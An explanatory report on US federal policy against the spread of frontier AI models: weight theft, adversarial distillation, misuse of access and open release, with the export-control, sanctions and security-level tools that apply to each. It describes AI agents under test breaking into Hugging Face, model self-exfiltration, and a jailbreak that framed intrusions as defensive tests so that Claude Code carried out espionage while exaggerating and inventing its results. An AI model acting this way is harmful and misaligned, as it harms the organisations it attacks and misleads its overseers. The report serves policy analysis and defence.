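# US federal policy on the spread of AI models to foreign and non-state actors, and the role of incidents

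## What is AI model proliferation, and which federal tools apply to it?

AI model proliferation is the spread of an artificial intelligence model, or of the ability to use it, to actors whom its developer or a government wants to exclude. US policy focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and aims to keep them from rival states, foreign competitors, and criminals and terrorists who act for no government (non-state actors). The word "proliferation" comes from arms control and fits only partly, because a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost, while a country that wants a missile has to build or buy one.

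No single federal law covers AI model proliferation. Agencies use voluntary agreements, as well as export controls, sanctions and purchasing rules that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes. How much each one helps depends on how the model spreads and who obtains it.

### Weights, access and copies

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They determine what the model can do, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a scale of access to models. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. Further along, customers use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. With API access, the weights stay on those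 servers. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are at the other end.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that while customers use a model through an API, its developer can monitor their use, update the safety filters, cut off an account or shut the whole system down. Once someone downloads the model, the developer can do none of this to that copy.

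Such a copy also spares its holder the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone with the weights then needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together) and the computing power to run the model. A capable thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) at the time.

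Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of an AI model. A hosting site can take the model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it and post it elsewhere. They can also ignore updates that fix flaws, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all users at once.

### Four ways a model spreads

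The first route is theft of the weights. RAND counted 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. The thief obtains the complete model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can then improve its security, but it cannot control the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day.

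Thieves can take know-how as well as weights. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that training techniques are harder to guard than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads, and an engineer can reveal one in conversation. Whoever obtains a technique still has to train their own model, but can do so faster and with fewer chips.

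In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Distillation is adversarial when a rival trains on the answers of another company's model without permission, usually at large scale. The rival doesn't need to break into the company's systems. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model partly by adversarially distilling Fable, a model of the US developer Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

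The copier ends up with a separate model that has some of the teacher's abilities and that it owns outright. How large a share of those abilities it gains is an open question. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article that favours sanctions against the Chinese laboratories, concedes that the public record does not show how much any one of them depends on distillation. The victim can close suspicious accounts during the copying, though networks of proxy accounts make them hard to spot. Once the student model exists, the victim has no control over it.

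Misuse of legitimate access leaves the developer with the most control. The user has an ordinary account, or uses somebody else's, and puts the model to a forbidden purpose. Sometimes the model complies, and sometimes the user needs a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. Developers have made their models more resistant to jailbreaks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The user obtains answers, or work done by an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction). The developer can cut off further access to both by closing the account, but this doesn't undo what the user has already done with them.

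Models also spread through open release, in which the developer publishes the weights itself. Every recipient gets the full model, just as a thief would. The developer may attach a licence, but criminals will ignore it. Recipients can also remove safeguards cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The term "proliferation" fits open release poorly, because the developer wants the model to spread and only a government might want to exclude anyone. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions.

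One route can also lead to another. A company that has distilled a closed American model can release the result with open weights, so that anyone can download it.

### What different recipients need

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the money, staff and time behind a single operation. The lowest is roughly one person with some training, several days and $1,000. The second is a professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000. The third is about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. It includes well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations, as well as disgruntled employees, who have far less money but already have inside access. The fourth is state-backed groups with around 100 people and $10 million. The highest is the few operations that the most capable states prioritise, with perhaps 1,000 people and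 $1 billion.

This scale measures what it takes to steal something. Using it is another matter, and there the order of difficulty changes.

A rival state has the staff and the money, but computing power is likely to limit it, because frontier weights take up terabytes and serving such a model to an army or a security service requires many advanced chips. A foreign company also needs chips, both to train a student model and to serve it to customers, as well as engineers skilled enough to make that model worth buying. US controls on chip exports therefore affect both the state and the company, however they obtained the model.

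Criminals need much less. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave an AI agent hacking exercises that people had tried in an earlier study. Those people had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder exercises. With the models available in April 2026, the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in API fees for the whole set, using instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. The exercises had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so a live company network would be a harder target. Even so, a novice can now do a lot with a subscription and a little patience, and chip controls don't restrict users who run the model on the developer's own servers.

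Terrorist groups are harder to classify, and Zhang proposes judging each one on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A group with money and patience may still lack a chemist or a laboratory, so a model that explains the chemistry would supply only part of what it needs. For a cyberattack, a group needs much less beyond the model, because the model can do the work itself.

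### Proliferation and loss of control

In all these cases an outsider obtains something, but a developer can also lose control of its own agents without anyone obtaining anything. That happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. A ban on exporting the model would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was using its own model. Stronger containment of test agents would also not stop a foreign laboratory from harvesting answers through an API.

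Policy debate still links proliferation with loss of control, partly out of confusion but also because the problems overlap. Skill at hacking makes a model worth stealing and also makes it dangerous if its developer loses control of it. Some defences address both problems. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must protect them from theft, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the accompanying code of practice extends this duty to "self-exfiltration", where a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. Such an escape would be a loss of control and could soon lead to proliferation.

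Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Legislators who want to respond to one tend to turn to a bill that is already pending. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, citing the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add containment rules to a pending bill on frontier AI.

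### What the federal tools can compel

A measure is mandatory if refusing it carries a legal penalty, and voluntary otherwise. A scheme is still voluntary even if a company feels heavy pressure to join from customers or from officials who also sign its contracts.

An executive order is the President's instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the President power over them. According to the National Law Review, the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and does not allow any of its provisions to be read as authority for mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The Cybersecurity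 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security directives only to federal agencies, and it helps operators of critical infrastructure find security resources. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models and works with developers voluntarily.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under that act. An exporter that ships without a required licence commits an offence. The rules also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign engineer counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without a public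 rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

Export controls are hard to apply to models because it can be unclear what counts as an export. Sending weights abroad is the easier case. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, with a presumption of denial for most destinations, according to the law-firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Trump administration has chosen not to enforce the rule.

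Whether export controls cover API access is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

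The Entity List is a BIS list of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled US items without a licence. The seller must comply with this rule, and the listed party mostly experiences it as a shortage. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reported that BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, in November 2026 over the risk that it would divert advanced chips. BIS had just begun to require licences for high-end AI chips going to Singapore and several other countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the listing went further because BIS reviews applications to supply a listed firm under a presumption of denial.

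The government has discretion over which companies it lists, and diplomacy can affect its decisions. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are broader. The President can freeze a foreign party's property within US reach and forbid Americans to deal with that party at all, so banks, cloud companies and customers must comply as well as exporters. The Treasury Department administers most of these programmes. Just Security warns that blocking a Chinese laboratory would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models.

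A procurement ban forbids agencies, and often their contractors, to buy or use a product, but it doesn't bind anyone else. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found new "sourcing prohibitions" in the fiscal 2027 defence bills. The government can also set conditions on what it buys. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence law directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to put them into contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). These requirements don't apply to developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

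A statute has the longest reach because Congress can impose duties on every developer in the country, attach penalties and give agencies new powers. Existing criminal statutes on hacking and fraud apply to anyone who uses a model to break into computers, and the June order directs the Attorney General to give such cases priority. But no statute known to be in force on 4 December 2026 required a developer to submit a new model for federal review. A measure passed by Congress is also not necessarily mandatory. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes an October proposal for guidance, which a company could decline to follow.

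The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (the White House science office) sets policy direction but cannot impose penalties. In an April 2026 memorandum, its director, Michael Kratsios, promised that the government would share information on distillation campaigns with US developers and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable for copying models.

The table shows which tools applied to each of the four routes as of early December 2026. The last row lists what none of the tools can reach.

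| Tool | Theft of weights | Adversarial distillation | Misuse of access | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary cooperation; no duty on developers to secure weights | No duty on developers; the separate April memorandum offers information | Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | No limit on release |
| Export licence | Binds a company that sends weights abroad; a thief does not apply for one | Disputed, because BIS long held that remote use is no export | Disputed for the same reason | January 2025 rule exempted it |
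| Entity List | Can cut a known recipient off from US chips | Can do the same to a named copier | Little effect on individuals with ordinary accounts | Can name a foreign publisher but cannot stop downloads |
| IEEPA sanction | Can freeze a known foreign thief's US assets and dealings | Can do the same to a foreign copier and its helpers | Can do the same to a named foreign group | Can bar US dealings with a foreign publisher; its models still run |
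| Procurement rule | Can require Pentagon contractors to protect weights | Can keep a copied model out of government use | None | Can keep a named model out of government use |
| Statute in force | Criminal law on computer intrusion | No statute aimed at it; bills proposed | Criminal law on hacking and fraud | None |
| Beyond all of them | The stolen copy once it is abroad | The finished student model | An unidentified user outside US jurisdiction | Every copy already downloaded |

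## How did the theft and misuse of AI models become a federal concern?

In early 2023 no federal rule dealt specifically with the weights of general-purpose AI models. That March, Meta's LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. RAND later counted two leaks, this one and the January 2024 leak of a model from the French developer Mistral.

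The White House first asked AI companies to act voluntarily. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed, among other commitments, to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them, but three months later the government added a binding requirement.

### The reporting duty of October 2023

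In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The term covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Each company had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them. It also had to report the results of its safety tests, including any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023).

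Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to train a model at the 10^26 threshold. It would take longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their maximum. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Such a threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing it has used, but it measures size, so it would miss a smaller model with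 dangerous skills.

The order's power over companies came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry towards defence needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies and makes wilful refusal a crime, so the order's reporting duty was mandatory, unlike most later federal measures on frontier models. Critics argued that a law for mobilising factories gave the President no authority to supervise software, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

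The reporting duty did not require a company to improve its security. A developer that kept its model weights on an employee's laptop would have complied by reporting this to Commerce.

The order also used IEEPA, the sanctions statute, to deal with foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Commerce proposed detailed rules on both subjects in 2024 but had finalised neither when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's.

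### RAND's five security levels

Under the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department could learn how a company protected its model weights, but it had no scale for rating that protection. RAND proposed one in its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to the methods chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also searched for records of real attacks. They included an attack route in their list of 38 if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made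 public. They sorted the routes into nine groups, including stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers.

The experts then helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-backed groups, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, where much of the evidence is secret. More than half of the interviewees worked or had worked for frontier AI companies, so they knew the systems well but had some interest in standards that such companies could afford.

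RAND defined one security level for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | One measure it adds | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login | Professional hackers |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices | Insiders and major criminal groups |
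| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that resists copying | Leading state-backed groups |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | The most capable states, in operations they give top priority |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations of those states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use | Possibly the same states; RAND claims only that level 5 could plausibly stop most such operations |

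For example, a developer at level 2 encrypts its weights, keeps them on central servers and requires a hardware security key, a small physical device, for sensitive work. If a professional hacker tricks an engineer into revealing her password, the hacker still can't reach the weights without her key, and her laptop holds no copy of them.

If the engineer herself wants to take the weights to a competitor, she already has the key and permission to use the servers. The company logs what she does, so it may later be able to work out what happened, but little prevents her from copying the weights. RAND states that level 2 does not account for insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

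At level 3 she could use the weights only through an interface built to prevent copying, and the most sensitive actions would need other people's approval. That would probably stop her, but it might not stop a state-backed group that found a flaw in the interface before its makers did. This is one reason level 4 adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes nearly twelve days, and somebody may notice in that time. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this limit. Some thought it extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

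RAND concluded that nobody could reach security level 5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Some experts believed that level 3 would withstand any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Congress or an agency seeking to require a security level by law could have found broad agreement on levels 1 and 2, but much less on the higher levels.

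### The Ding case

Google had meanwhile suffered a theft much like the engineer's. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, began copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers, including the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from detecting the copying immediately. He continued for about a year, during which he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and set about founding another. Google found suspicious uploads only in December 2023, and he resigned the same month.

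Federal prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in February 2025. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. It carries a maximum sentence of fifteen years per count, compared with ten for theft of trade secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of each offence.

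Prosecutors can therefore win a case over stolen AI technology with laws that Congress wrote in the 1990s. But this case was fairly favourable to them because Ding lived in California, where the FBI could search his home. A thief who works from abroad is much harder to bring before a jury. Ding also took designs and software, so his trial didn't test whether a closed model's weights count as a trade secret, though on the same reasoning they should.

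Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers therefore argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees were not secret. The jury disagreed, but a developer with looser security than Google's might lose that argument. The law thus gives companies some reason to guard their weights, although it doesn't require them to.

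### Open weights and the case for monitoring

Some developers make their model weights available to anyone, and neither RAND's security levels nor trade-secret law applies to those weights. Executive Order 14110 also asked for a study of such open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

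NTIA considered the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. Restricting a model achieves little if the dangerous information it provides is also available in any library. The agency weighed this added risk against the benefits of openness. Small companies and academic researchers can build on an open model without the developer's permission, and a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient data elsewhere.

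NTIA saw no case yet for restrictions, but it could not rule out that one would emerge. It therefore advised the government to monitor what models can do, compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. Possible actions included restricting the release of weights.

If monitoring reveals a danger only after a model's release, officials can't recall the copies, so the discovery only helps them with the next model. Monitoring works better while closed models are well ahead of open ones, because tests on the closed models then give some warning of what anyone will be able to download later. As that lead shrinks, the government has less time to act on a warning.

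Foreign theft was also becoming a concern for the intelligence agencies. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden made foreign operations against American AI developers a top priority for intelligence collection and told agencies to pass relevant warnings to the companies.

### An export control on weights

The Biden administration went further in its final week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled exports, under a new classification, 4E091. It also created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

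BIS chose to control weights because outsiders can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture far more easily than they can train new weights. It also saw some risk of theft in every foreign country, including allies with strong export controls, so exporters would need a licence for every destination. As *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains, BIS would normally approve applications for eighteen partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse the rest.

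Officials reviewing an application would consider how capable the model was and what security the recipient had agreed to. The measure came closer than any earlier federal measure to requiring protection for weights, but it covered only copies sent abroad, not those a company kept in the United States.

The threshold was again 10^26 training operations, and it included later training such as fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out three exemptions:

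- Published weights were free of control. This released most open-weight models, depending on their licence terms.
- A closed model was also free if it had used less computing in training than the largest model with published weights.
- So was a closed model built on published weights, as long as the additional training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

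If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer operations, even those above 10^26. Another company could have trained the published model further with 2 × 10^25 operations and exported the result freely, because the added training would have been less than 10 per cent of the original (3 × 10^25).

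Exemptions like these make sense because a foreign buyer who can download a larger model for free gains little from a smaller one. But they also meant that any developer could narrow the control for everyone by publishing a very large model. And because two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability, a closed model might have become exempt while it was still far better than anything available for download.

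The rule reached beyond American developers to cover weights trained abroad if the developer had used certain chips or equipment under US export jurisdiction. ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which reproduces the amendments, includes a warning to cloud companies about customers who want help training a model that 4E091 would cover. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria, so the rule was preparation for future ones.

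Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department focused instead on how American chips were used. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned at the same time that a foreign company could be put on the Entity List if it trained models for Chinese-headquartered firms that might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. The warning did not cover model weights themselves.

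The rule remained in force for another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, though the department acted as if it no longer existed. It also found that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. That finding supported Congress's right to review the decision but did not make the department start enforcing the rule.

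BIS removed the control in November 2026, in a rule mostly about remote use of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule deletes most of the Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091, effective 19 November. The parts it keeps concern chips. In the new rule, BIS states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

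BIS therefore no longer has a classification for model weights. It can still send an "is informed" letter to one company, but other developers can't tell from the regulations whether their own models would qualify.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration published its own approach, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan aims for wide use of American models abroad and encourages companies to release open-weight models. To counter theft, it asks the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

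The plan would also have Homeland Security set up a centre through which companies and agencies share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks with their developers, and would assess models from rival countries. The plan also calls for technical standards to help data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies withstand attacks by the most capable states. This is roughly the aim of RAND's level 5, applied to a small number of government workloads.

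These are recommendations to agencies and don't oblige private companies to do anything. The 2023 order required companies to tell the government about their security. The plan relies much more on the government offering them help, which is useful to a developer that already wants to guard its weights but gives officials no way to deal with one that won't spend the money.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

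Federal measures had so far mostly concerned who held a model. In November 2025, Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a case in which possession of the model made no difference. The case involved a group that the company called GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told the model that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The model searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical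 work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts, and informed the victims and the authorities.

Outside security researchers questioned Anthropic's account. The company published no technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that would let other defenders confirm the story or look for the same intruders. It didn't explain how it had calculated the 80 to 90 per cent, and counting keystrokes or requests would give a very different figure from counting difficult decisions. The group had relied largely on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first claimed thousands of requests per second instead of thousands in total, often several per second.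 Some critics, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get regulation that would hurt open models. The Chinese government denied involvement.

The report itself contains evidence against the idea that Claude hacked almost autonomously. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its work. The claim about how much of the work Claude did is therefore the weakest. It is easier to believe that somebody misused Claude for real intrusions, since Anthropic was admitting that its safeguards had failed for a time, but that claim also relies on the company's word.

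If the account is broadly right, the policy tools of the previous two years would have done little to stop the campaign. The group did not need to steal weights, and export control 4E091 would not have applied even if BIS had enforced it, because no weights left the country. Anthropic already refused to sell its services in China, but the group obtained accounts anyway. The company could stop the campaign because the model ran on its own servers. Before the end of November, the House Homeland Security Committee had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

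### What protects weights today

As of December 2026, the main protection for a frontier model's weights is whatever security its developer chooses to pay for. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five-level scheme to training techniques and counted 44 ways to steal them. They wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower levels' measures. It is hard to be more definite because no federal law gives an agency general authority to inspect a developer's security.

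Hacking, trade-secret theft and economic espionage are crimes, so the law clearly binds anyone who steals model weights, even where it doesn't require the owner to protect them. Pentagon contractors must meet the security terms in their contracts. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The most direct duty on developers to prevent theft is still in the European Union's AI Act, which also binds American companies that offer the riskiest models in the EU.

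Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would impose a federal duty on companies that hold or seek Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. A defence contractor with large enough contracts would therefore be covered if it built its product on a frontier developer's model, but a small developer with one large contract and its own modest model would not.

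Covered companies would report with each bid how they vet staff, control access, check suppliers and prevent the theft of model weights, and would certify this information again at least every 90 days. They would also report material security incidents, such as espionage or the copying of a model. They would have 72 hours to notify the department of anything that presented an acute national security risk, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

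Like the 2023 order, the bill is about reporting, and its guidance on insider threats would be voluntary. A company could reveal poor security and still comply, though the Pentagon would know about the poor security before signing a contract. The 72-hour notice would be more useful after a theft, when the government may still be able to trace the copy or warn others.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It will not take effect unless both chambers pass it and the President signs it, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors attach it to another measure. Even if enacted, it would impose no duty on a frontier developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon, directly or through a contractor. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

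## How are models copied through their own answers, and what has Washington done about it?

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, customers can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own model on the answers they buy. This technique, called distillation, began as a way to reduce running costs. In 2015, Google researchers described using it to compress a large model into a smaller one.

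### How the student learns

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at fixing faulty software. Its engineers collect tens of thousands of faulty programs, because the student model will improve mostly at whatever the questions cover. They send the programs to the teacher model and save its repairs, along with its reasoning if they can get it. They can then run each repaired program and discard those that still fail.

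They then train the student on the remaining examples. The training software goes through each answer one token at a time, checks what probability the student gave to the teacher's next token, and adjusts the student's weights to raise it. It does this by reducing the sum of −ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all tokens, where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the student's probability for that token. A probability of 5 per cent adds about 3.0 to the sum, while a probability of 90 per cent adds about 0.1. With enough examples, the student writes repairs much like the teacher's, often for programs outside the training set too.

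A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher gave each possible token. An outside customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher chose, so its student learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

The teacher can also score the student's answers. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using its model Claude in this way, and of asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is valuable because it gives the student a method to imitate as well as a result.

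In an April memorandum quoted by Asia Times, the White House acknowledges that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Its concern, according to ASIS International, is that they can seem to match the original on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If a laboratory has copied mostly coding answers, a coding test will therefore make its model look closer to the original than it is overall. Copying answers also requires a reasonably good model to start from, which stealing weights does not.

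A model's safeguards may not carry over to a copy trained on its answers. Whoever makes the copy can delete every refusal from the training data, and Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the original protections. Such models can still have other restrictions. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

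Permitted distillation uses the same technique, so a provider can rarely tell from a single request whether it is part of an illicit campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. An honest customer might well send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

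### The February 2026 disclosures

In a letter to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" through new, disguised methods (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Fox News reported that DeepSeek employees had allegedly used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's geographic restrictions. On the same day, Google said it had seen campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models.

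Anthropic published more detailed figures on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

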